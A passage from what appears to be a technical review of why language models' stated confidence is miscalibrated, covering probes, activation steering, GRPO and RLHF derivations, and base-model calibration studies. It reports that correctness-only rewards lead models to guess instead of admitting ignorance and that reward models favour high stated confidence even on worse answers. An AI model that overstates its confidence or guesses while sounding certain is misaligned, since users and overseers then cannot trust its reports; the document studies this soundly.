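$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{token probabilities}}.$$

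The six summaries together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, and the activations explained a further 38%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But the additional information in the ratings did not make them a better guide to correctness than token probabilities. The average log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

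*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence reflects its willingness to commit to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence in each answer. In a separate step, they decided whether to show each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt.

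That difference could arise even if the ratings contained only information about correctness. If a model withholds every answer rated below some threshold, the ratings will predict its decisions perfectly, even if they predict correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for. In four models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). So the ratings seem to include something like willingness to stand by an answer, separate from the evidence that the answer is right.

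In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran predicted correctness at least as well by combining the model's ratings with its token probabilities. So the activations at this position held a clear signal of commitment but little extra information about correctness.

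### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

A model's stated confidence might not use the best signal of correctness in its activations. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the internal signals of accuracy and stated confidence in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used one prompt to ask only for a solution and another to ask only for a rating of how likely the model was to solve the problem. A linear probe on activations from the solution prompt predicted the model's accuracy on each question, measured over 50 attempts. A second probe, on activations from the rating prompt, predicted the stated confidence.

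For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions. The researchers then compared the probes' weights, $w_a$ for accuracy and $w_c$ for confidence, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_a, w_c) = \frac{w_a \cdot w_c}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert}.$$

This is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

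The two signals can be related even when the cosine between their probes' weights is near 0, because the covariance of the probes' outputs is $w_a^\top \Sigma\, w_c$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for each signal. Removing all ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, depending on the layer. The most closely related combinations of directions from the two sets had a correlation of at most 0.40. The signals are therefore largely, but not completely, separate.

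The relationship between confidence and accuracy in the model's activations changed when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. This time, Miao and Ungar found a confidence direction by subtracting the average activation for low confidence from the average for high confidence, and found an accuracy direction the same way. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for both. They call this the reasoning contamination effect, and suggest that the model treats the effort of solving a hard problem as a reason for confidence.

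This explanation is doubtful. In the joint prompt, the researchers told the model to give its rating before solving the problem, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the reversal, although preparing to solve the problem might have. Cacioli cites the effect to explain a result from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where longer reasoning went with lower confidence (a partial correlation of −0.36, controlling for difficulty). But if effort inflated confidence, longer reasoning should go with higher confidence.

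### Steering each rating towards a probe's estimate

Miao and Ungar used the two signals to correct stated confidence without retraining the model. To find a direction in the model's activations that changes its stated confidence, they had the model rate its confidence on each question under 11 sets of instructions, some urging caution and others urging trust in its own reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, then averaged these differences over all questions. They compared ratings within each question to control for difficulty.

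1. The accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of solving the problem. Isotonic regression, fitted on held-out questions, calibrates this estimate.
2. A curve from other held-out questions shows which steering strength $\alpha$ produces that level of stated confidence on average.
3. The model rates the question 50 times while the researchers add $\alpha$ times the direction to its activations. The average is the corrected confidence.

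For example, Qwen's average rating on MATH was 66.0% without steering and 35.7% at a strength of −0.5. If the probe estimates a 36% chance of success, the method would set the strength to about −0.5.

| Model on MATH | ECE before | ECE after | Average error per question before | Average error per question after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.202 | 0.105 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.400 | 0.093 |
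| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

These are large improvements, but the information about accuracy comes from a probe trained on graded answers. The researchers could have shown users the probe's estimate directly, without steering or 50 extra ratings. The experiment shows that they can move stated confidence to a chosen value, but not that the model can use its own accuracy signal. They also didn't compare the results with stated confidence rescaled on the same labels.

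### Late components that raise confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that produce high ratings for wrong answers. They studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered factual questions and then rated their answers from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a copy of the conversation with the correct answer in its place. They measured the model's preference for high ratings as

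$$L = \text{mean score of high ratings} - \text{mean score of low ratings},$$

where the scores are the values that the network assigns to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. The high ratings included 85 and 90, and the low ones included 10 and 20.

The researchers kept the cases where inserting the correct answer sharply lowered $L$, and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the drop. In Qwen, the 3,000 most important connections, out of 527,743, reproduced at least 70% of the effect. Removing the same number from either model eliminated about three-quarters of the preference for high ratings. Most of the important components in Qwen were in the last third of its layers, and eight of the top ten components on one dataset were also in the top ten on both others.

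To reduce overconfidence, the researchers subtracted an average "overconfident" pattern from the outputs of the top ten components as the model chose its rating. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen, from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama, and from 0.647 to 0.068 for Qwen2.5-7B. Improvements were smaller on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where the smaller Qwen model's ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.188.

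These gains seem to come mostly from closing the level gap. In all four comparisons, Platt scaling of the stated numbers gave a lower ECE (0.008 to 0.036) than the best steering result (0.020 to 0.103). Zhao and colleagues don't report whether steering improved AUROC. When they increased the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 for Llama on PopQA, ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.020 but the Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161, which suggests that strong steering can make the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

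In a control experiment, Qwen gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", and researchers replaced this with the correct "politician", the plausible but wrong "priest", or the nonsensical "board game". Across many such questions, the preference for high ratings fell by 8.5 points with the correct answer, 7.7 with a plausible wrong one and 8.7 with an unrelated one. The components seem to respond to whether the answer is the one the model gave, not to whether it is correct.

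This conclusion applies only to the selected cases, where a correct answer lowered confidence. Zhao and colleagues also analysed cases where a correct answer raised confidence, and found a different group of components with no overlap in the top ten. The overconfident components may therefore be only part of the system that produces ratings, alongside others that do respond to correct answers.

### Overconfidence in words and in numbers

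The answer format also affects how overconfident a model appears. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short logic puzzles about an object hidden in one of three boxes. In 300 of the puzzles, the clues ruled out too few boxes to settle the question. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of these when it answered in words such as "is" or "might be", 27% when it could also reply "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

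The researchers then used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's computation as many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Suppressing 20 features associated with uncertainty reduced correct verbal expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%, whereas suppressing 20 certainty features did not affect answers that were rightly certain. They conclude that certainty is the model's default, and that a small group of features overrides it when the evidence is incomplete.

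Strengthening the uncertainty features threefold corrected about 94% of 34 errors in confidence expressed in words. It also turned 30 of 82 wrongly certain answers into "I don't know", but corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident numerical ratings. In those cases, the model already gave a rating of 5 an average probability of 0.95, so the threefold increase was too weak to change the rating. Numerical ratings seem to need a stronger correction, at least in this one small model without written reasoning. These results fit earlier evidence from *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* that uncertainty in wording has its own direction in activation space.

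### From evaluation to stated number

The studies fit together fairly well if stated confidence goes wrong at two points. First, the network has evaluated an answer by the time it finishes processing it, but this evaluation reflects commitment to the answer more than correctness. Second, when the network is asked for a rating, it retrieves the evaluation, and later layers turn it into a number that is usually too high. Retrieval peaks about halfway through the layers in Gemma, and the components linked to overconfidence in Qwen are mostly in the last third. This sequence is plausible but unconfirmed because the two findings come from different models.

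A problem in the late layers would explain most of the level gap. It can also widen the ranking gap, because pushing nearly every rating to the top of the scale removes the differences between them. But correcting the late layers can't add information about correctness that the retrieved evaluation lacks. Miao and Ungar describe overconfidence as a failure of readout rather than knowledge, and Sarfati and colleagues similarly blame self-report rather than self-knowledge. That description is reasonable when a probe predicts correctness better than the model's stated confidence does, but the readout then has to use a different signal, not just rescale the existing one.

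None of these studies follows a model through the stages of training, so they can't show which stage caused the mismatch. Kumaran and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues studied only post-trained models. Miao and Ungar found nearly perpendicular directions in a base model, which suggests that the separation doesn't depend on post-training. Confidence directions taken from base models still worked in their instruction-tuned versions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering with such a direction lowered average confidence from 87.8% to 11.4% or raised it to 95.8%.

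Post-training changes the confidence a model states. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), instruction tuning raised a Llama model's average stated confidence on a set of school science questions from 49.2% to 90.4%, while accuracy stayed at 82.2%. Average confidence therefore went from 33 points below accuracy to 8 points above it. Across the models Zhang and colleagues compared, the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence averaged 0.191 for base models and 0.287 for instruction-tuned ones. Both comparisons cover every training stage between the base and released models, so neither isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

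## Why would rewarding only correct answers distort confidence?

A correctness check does not depend on how confident an answer sounds, so any effect on confidence must come from how the training algorithm changes the network. A single GRPO update is the place to look for this effect.

### One GRPO update

GRPO turns the rewards of a group of attempts at a prompt $x$ into advantages. Attempt $i$ has a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In the version that Ma and colleagues use, its advantage is

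$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma},$$

where $m$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. If 6 of 8 attempts are correct, then $m = 0.75$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} = 0.433$. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.25/0.433, or +0.58, and each wrong one has −0.75/0.433, or −1.73. If all eight are correct, every advantage is 0 and the question teaches the model nothing.

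The network's weights $\theta$ then move in the direction

$$g = \sum_i A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t}),$$

where $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $i$ and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives it. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change in the weights that makes the token more likely. All tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, whether or not they helped to produce the answer. If a correct attempt ends with "Confidence: 95%", the update pushes those tokens up by +0.58 along with the rest.

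### The average push on stated confidence is zero

It may look as if GRPO rewards confidence whenever the model is right, but on average it doesn't. Let $y$ be the reasoning and answer, and $c$ the confidence statement that follows. The reward $R(y)$ ignores $c$, so the expected reward is

$$J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)\sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y).$$

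The inner sum is 1 whatever confidence the model states, so a model that always says "99%" gets the same reward as one that gives the same answers but always says "10%".

The gradient gives the same result. Once the answers in the group are fixed, so are their advantages. For an answer with advantage $A$, the average contribution of the confidence tokens is

$$A\sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x,y) = A\,\nabla_\theta \sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid x,y) = A\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

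Suppose that after a certain answer, the model says "95%" with probability 0.7 and "60%" with probability 0.3. When it samples "95%", the update changes the network's score for "95%" by $0.3A$. When it samples "60%", the update changes that score by $-0.7A$. The average change is $0.7 \times 0.3A - 0.3 \times 0.7A = 0$, whether the answer is right or wrong.

The derivation assumes that the model states its confidence last. A confidence figure before the reasoning or a phrase such as "let me check that" during it can influence the answer, so the reward can favour or suppress either one. Some versions of GRPO also divide each attempt's update by its length, which breaks the exact cancellation when confidence statements differ in length.

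Dividing by $\sigma$ does not distort confidence here, because $\sigma$ depends only on the answers. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that it does cause overconfidence in a different kind of training, where the reward scores the stated probability itself.

### What can still move it

Three things can change stated confidence even though the reward does not depend on it. The most important is probably that the network uses the same weights to reason and to rate its answers. An update that makes good reasoning more likely also changes how the network calculates the rating, and the derivation does not determine the direction of that change. Ma and colleagues' GRPO run seems to be an example. They trained on ordinary mathematics problems and added a request for confidence only for the methods that reward it. The attempts in the GRPO run therefore probably contained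 no confidence figures, yet the AUROC of stated confidence fell almost to chance.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) provides more direct evidence that training updates affect more than their target. As a model's answers to questions it had solved became less varied, it also gave fewer distinct answers than the base model to questions it had not solved.

Chance is another source of distortion. In practice, an update uses only one sampled confidence statement per attempt. If the correct attempts in a group happen to say "95%" more often than usual, that figure becomes more likely, and nothing in the reward later reverses the change. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) reports the same process in a toy model with three equally good outputs. The outputs started with equal probabilities, and GRPO amplified whichever one was favoured by the sampling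 until it dominated. For stated confidence, this process would reduce the variety of figures without favouring high ones. But small models already put most of their ratings near the top of the scale, so a high figure would usually dominate.

The optimiser can also introduce a bias. GRPO usually takes several steps on one batch of attempts, and a rule called clipping stops it from pushing a token's probability further once that probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.05 reaches its upper limit at 0.06, while a token at 0.95 never reaches its limit because a probability can't exceed 1. The upper limit therefore restricts rare tokens but not common ones, which lowers entropy. The lower limit raises entropy because it stops rare tokens from becoming even less likely.

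*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect by training models on random rewards, which contain no information. With both clipping limits at 20%, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. In a separate test with real rewards, the upper limit affected entropy about three times as much as the lower limit.

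When a model states its confidence after its answer, a correctness reward acts much like a random reward on the confidence token. Clipping could then push a model that mostly says "95%" towards saying it every time, though none of these studies tested that directly. The direction of the effect also depends on the settings. In simulations in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), random rewards without clipping raised entropy when one option was already dominant. Bereket and Leskovec found no effect of clipping on calibration, but their reward scored the stated probability, so it could correct any drift.

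Some versions of GRPO include a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. This would also limit drift in stated confidence, but only by pulling it back toward the starting model's level, even if that level was badly calibrated. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, describe omitting the penalty as common practice, and Ma and colleagues set it to zero.

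### Does the reward force the output distribution to collapse?

The reward directly affects output-distribution confidence because it acts on the tokens of the answer. Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence is a structural consequence of rewarding whole attempts. They propose that without an entropy reward, any optimal model gives all its probability to a single correct attempt. Their proof treats the expected reward as a linear function of the attempts' probabilities. Such a function reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region, and each corner is a model that always writes the same text.

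The theorem guarantees that some optimum lies at a corner, but other optima can lie elsewhere. If a problem has three correct solutions, a model that always writes the first gets a reward of 1, and so does a model that writes each of them a third of the time. The appendix to the same paper acknowledges that every distribution over correct attempts has the same optimal value, but the proof then considers only the corners, which assumes the conclusion. Lochab and colleagues correctly state that all these distributions receive the same reward, so a model can maximize it with or without collapsing onto one solution.

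A model that always writes the same correct solution to a question isn't overconfident on that question. Ma and colleagues therefore also argue that, because the network's outputs change smoothly with its input, a model that is nearly certain about a training question will be nearly certain about very similar ones, where the same answer may be wrong. This is plausible for small changes to a question, but it explains little about the model's confidence on unfamiliar ones.

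The case for collapse has to come from the training dynamics. Suppose four of the six correct attempts in the earlier group use one method and two use another. The first method receives a total push of 4 × 0.58, or 2.31, and the second receives 1.15. In Lochab and colleagues' analysis, the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct solutions' probabilities is

$$\eta\,A^{+}K\,(\pi_1 - \pi_2),$$

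where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A^{+}$ the advantage of a correct attempt and $K$ the size of the group. The more common solution gains, which makes it more common still in the next group. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, so it rarely gets any support.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) also proves, in a simplified setting, that GRPO without a KL penalty loses diversity. These proofs depend on the update rule as well as the reward. Under the natural policy gradient, which Park and colleagues also analyse, two equally rewarded solutions would keep the same probability ratio on average. The loss is also avoidable in practice. Lochab and colleagues changed GRPO to give rarer correct solutions more weight. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 68.4% to 73.2%, while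 accuracy on single attempts stayed at about 34%.

When a model stops using alternative methods to solve a problem, the probability of the text it writes rises, and Ma and colleagues use that probability as a confidence measure. Semantic entropy doesn't change if all the methods lead to the same answer, because it falls only when the model's final answers become more alike.

The reward does force this when the model is unsure. Suppose a model can't tell 100 questions apart, and "A" is correct for 70 of them and "B" for 30. Always answering "A" gets an average reward of 0.70, while answering "A" with probability 0.7 gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. The best policy is always to answer "A", so repeated sampling would suggest complete certainty even though the model is right only 70% of the time. Supervised training on the same questions minimises $-\log p(\text{correct answer})$, which is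 lowest on average when the model gives "A" a probability of exactly 0.7. This is a better reason than the proposition to expect overconfidence in the output distribution, since it applies to the cases where the model can be wrong.

Wrong attempts may not converge in the same way. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) concludes that training sharpens the distribution over correct attempts but flattens it over incorrect ones. That would make errors on the training questions more varied and easier to detect by sampling. But the loss of variety on unsolved questions described above would make errors more consistent, so the theory doesn't settle which effect to expect.

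### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues' other theoretical result concerns the average confidence $\text{Conf}$ over a model's attempts at one question. Let $\phi(y)$ be the confidence attached to attempt $y$, and let $\ell$ be a calibration loss that compares $\text{Conf}$ with accuracy. They assume that the model is overconfident on the question and that correct attempts have higher confidence than wrong ones, so $\text{Cov}(R,\phi) > 0$. They then derive

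$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\,\text{Conf}}\,\text{Cov}(R,\phi) < 0.$$

The left side measures whether the step that most improves accuracy also improves calibration, and a negative value means the two conflict. The formula also assumes the model can adjust the probability of each attempt separately.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in half of its attempts, with a confidence of 0.9 when it is correct and 0.8 when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 0.85. If training raises accuracy to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.86, although the model's confidence in each answer is unchanged. The formula describes this effect, which is compatible with the zero average push on confidence tokens because only the mix of answers has changed.

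But overconfidence has shrunk from 35 points to 26. The derivation leaves this out because it holds accuracy fixed when differentiating the calibration loss, even though the loss depends on it. If $\ell$ is the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, including the missing term changes the result to $\text{Var}(R) - \text{Cov}(R,\phi)$. This can't be negative when confidence lies between 0 and 1, and in the example it is 0.25 − 0.025. The proposition therefore doesn't explain why training for accuracy would worsen calibration.

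A calibration reward can still conflict with correctness if it lowers average confidence by making confident attempts less likely, because those attempts are more often correct. This conflict affects rewards that combine correctness with confidence, but not a reward that ignores confidence.

### Decision tokens that copy the reasoning

Yaldiz and colleagues offer a more concrete explanation for one kind of output-distribution confidence. They studied tasks with a fixed set of options, such as labelling a prompt "safe" or "unsafe", and measured confidence as the probability of the token for the chosen option. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

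The researchers first sampled 64 attempts per question before any training of their own. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the attempts, depending on the model and dataset, the model gave the decision token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. They then replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from another question that had led to a different decision. The model switched to the decision implied by the new text in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1.

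They conclude that the decision token extracts a conclusion already reached in the reasoning. Its probability shows how clearly the text points to an option, not whether the text is right. They also argue that GRPO can't fix this, because almost no attempts have moderate probabilities that it could reinforce.

The experiments support the first conclusion well. The second is true but incomplete, since GRPO would not favour moderate probabilities even if they were common. As in the example with "A" and "B", the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely option. The paper describes its starting models as base models, but the released Qwen3 models had already been through post-training, which may have contributed to the extreme probabilities. The study also used no probes, so a decision token that doesn't reflect uncertainty doesn't show that the hidden states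 lack information about it.

### Preference training rewards confidence directly

In RLHF, the reward can depend on the confidence statement, so the average push on the confidence tokens can be nonzero. If the reward model scores "95%" higher than "60%" by $\delta$ after the same answer, the average push on "95%" in the earlier example is $0.7 \times 0.3 \times \delta$, or $0.21\delta$.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* measured this preference on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with one response in each pair labelled as better. The researchers added a random confidence score to the responses, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They tested ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO, a language model that was trained directly on preference pairs and whose probabilities imply a reward.

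| Pair of responses | Preference counted | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better and worse, no confidence scores | For the worse response | 8% | 25% |
| Better with low confidence, worse with high | For the worse response | 59% | 36% |
| The better response twice, with high and low confidence | For high confidence | 97% | 60% |
| The worse response twice, with high and low confidence | For high confidence | 87% | 59% |

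The last two rows are the clearest test because the text is identical except for the confidence score. ArmoRM favoured high confidence even on the worse responses, where a calibrated judge would favour low confidence.

In the same paper, the researchers also trained a Llama 3 8B model with such a reward, using PPO, the algorithm on which GRPO is based. In one version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward could influence those scores. When this model answered without written reasoning, the AUROC of its stated confidence was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six test datasets. When training didn't include those requests, the AUROC was 0.58 on CommonsenseQA and 0.65 on the science questions of SciQ. Mistral 7B showed no consistent difference, so the size of the effect depends on the model or its reward model.

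Training on comparisons can distort a model's probabilities even when the comparisons are not biased towards confidence. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with a model that accurately predicted the outcomes of a simulated robot push. A truthful judge then compared pairs of possible outcomes and chose the one closer to what had happened. After standard preference training, the model gave 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that never occurred in the simulation. Such outcomes can still win comparisons if they are closer to what happened than the alternative. Training on the same comparisons with a formula that accounted for the judge's rule did not produce the shift.

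### Guessing pays, and admitting ignorance doesn't

A correctness reward does directly discourage one expression of uncertainty, declining to answer, as Adam Kalai and co-workers argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Their proof covers any uncertainty about which answer the grader will accept. Some answer must have a positive chance of being accepted, so abstaining is never the best choice. Their argument is about benchmarks, most of which use this kind of grading, but it applies equally to RLVR.

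GRPO gives the model a strong incentive to guess. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, seven say "I don't know" and one guesses correctly. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the guess has an advantage of +2.65 and each abstention has an advantage of −0.38. One lucky guess is enough to push the model towards guessing on similar questions.

Rewarding only correct answers explains why a model would stop abstaining, but not why it would state 95% confidence in a guess, since a hedged guess gets the same reward. The reason may be that the same weights produce both the answers and the confidence ratings. Kumaran found that stated confidence reflects willingness to commit to an answer more than correctness. If training makes a model more willing to commit, the same internal change could raise its ratings. None of these studies tests that link, but it would explain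 why stated confidence tends to drift upwards.

### A reason for the internal signal to improve

The reward can also favour better recognition of errors, at least while the model can still change its answer. Suppose a reasoning model's first answer is right 60% of the time, and a fresh attempt at the same problem is right half the time. If the model retries 80% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, its final accuracy is

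$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.73.$$

Retrying the same number of answers at random would give 56%, which is worse than never retrying. The gain comes entirely from telling right answers from wrong ones, so training on correctness could strengthen the activations the model uses to do this. Training could instead raise accuracy by improving the first answer, which might leave error recognition unchanged. It also creates no pressure to recognise errors after the final answer, because doing so can no longer affect the reward.

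Ma and colleagues suggest that GRPO distorts the model's internal signal. They base this on a classifier trained on their GRPO model's outputs, which had an AUROC of only 0.642 on the AIME 2024 competition problems. But the classifier's inputs were the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, not hidden states. Its weak result is therefore evidence about the output distribution, and the activations could still contain a better signal.

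Correctness training can reward a model for recognising its errors while it reasons, because that helps it reach the right answer, but it doesn't reward reporting them afterwards. This could widen the ranking gap.

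## What does reinforcement learning do to expressed confidence?

Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's output distribution on fewer answers, though how much this harms calibration depends on the method and the test. Its effect on stated confidence is less consistent. One GRPO run made the model's stated confidence almost useless for ranking answers, while some reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated after reinforcement learning. In many comparisons, changes attributed to reinforcement learning may instead come from longer reasoning or harder questions.

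### Early measurements of RLHF models

In an early comparison from 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their base models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options by letter so that each answer was a single token. The RLHF versions of these models looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

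A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. If a model gives one option 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the first to 0.68. Because the same temperature worked on all three tests, RLHF seems to have sharpened the distribution by a similar amount on each, without losing the information about which answers were doubtful. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

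OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the other work usually cited for this kind of damage. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites both as evidence that RLHF often harms calibration on multiple-choice questions.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) reached a milder conclusion in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They trained LLaMA-7B with instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, and then with RLHF. They measured the ECE of its next-token probabilities on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia passages and on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Instruction tuning on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples generated by a GPT model, hurt calibration, and more passes through the data generally made it worse. The RLHF stage, three epochs of PPO, caused no significant further harm.

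That result is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. The PPO run used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Zhu and colleagues found that LoRA also limited the damage instruction tuning did to calibration, with ECE often changing by only about 0.001 during training. The small effect of RLHF may therefore be due to LoRA. The starting model was also already miscalibrated, so the experiment can't show what RLHF would do to a well-calibrated one.

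### Why base models can be calibrated over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning, as in semantic entropy, so that different wordings of the same answer counted together. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, the confidence is 0.70. If the model is calibrated, the largest group is correct for 70% of the questions with a confidence of 0.70.

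Nothing in base training explicitly asks for this. The researchers' explanation starts from the training loss, which is $-\log p$ of the correct text. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could multiply the probability of every answer in the largest group by 0.64 and rescale, which would lower its confidence from 70% to 60%. The average loss would fall by

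$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats per question.}$$

An easy adjustment would therefore lower the miscalibrated model's loss. The researchers prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, based only on the model's confidence, can lower its loss.

The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It depends on base training finding any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, and on the model having some estimate of its confidence before it starts writing. To make Paris answers less likely overall, the network has to adjust the probability of the first token based on how likely it already is to eventually answer "Paris". This requires information about which answers the model tends to give, but not about which answer is correct.

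This leads to three predictions:

1. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated over meanings.
2. Reinforcement learning and preference training can break this calibration, because they don't minimise the same loss.
3. Written reasoning can break it even in a base model, because the model often can't predict its final answer before working it out.

The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or with written reasoning, but it doesn't imply that calibration must fail in those cases.

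### Testing the predictions

The researchers ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, two mathematical datasets, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models. Nearly all the base models, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

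Most of those comparisons cover all of post-training. The closest comparison of individual stages uses three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on preference pairs. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

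This result fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning minimises the same kind of loss as base training, but DPO does not. It appears to conflict with the damage from supervised tuning that Zhu and colleagues found. But the theory assumes that training stops before the model overfits, and repeated passes over a small, uniform dataset could violate that assumption. The two studies also measure different kinds of output-distribution confidence. Neither tests RLVR, so the Mistral result is direct evidence only about preference training.

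The third prediction held on mathematics. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step but calibrated when they had to answer immediately. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The model's confidence is 60%, but its most common answer is correct. If this happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is about 40 points too low. Instruction-tuned models that wrote out their reasoning were also underconfident on the school problems of GSM8K, but overconfident on harder competition-style problems.

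The researchers also trained small LoRA adapters to predict the distribution of a model's final answers directly from the question, using five Qwen2.5 base models and three answer styles on GSM8K. When the adapter learned the distribution easily, the original model was usually well calibrated. The distributions that were hard to learn were mostly those for answers with written reasoning. These 15 results on one dataset support the link between a model's ability to predict its own answers and its calibration, but they can't establish the mechanism.

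Written reasoning complicates any measurement of RLVR's effect because researchers normally test RLVR models with reasoning switched on. A fair comparison would therefore let the base model reason too. If a base model that reasons starts out underconfident by this measure, some sharpening would improve its calibration before further sharpening made it overconfident.

### Confidence during a GRPO run

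Ma and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence during RLVR. Over about 120 steps of GRPO on mathematics, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the confidence bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

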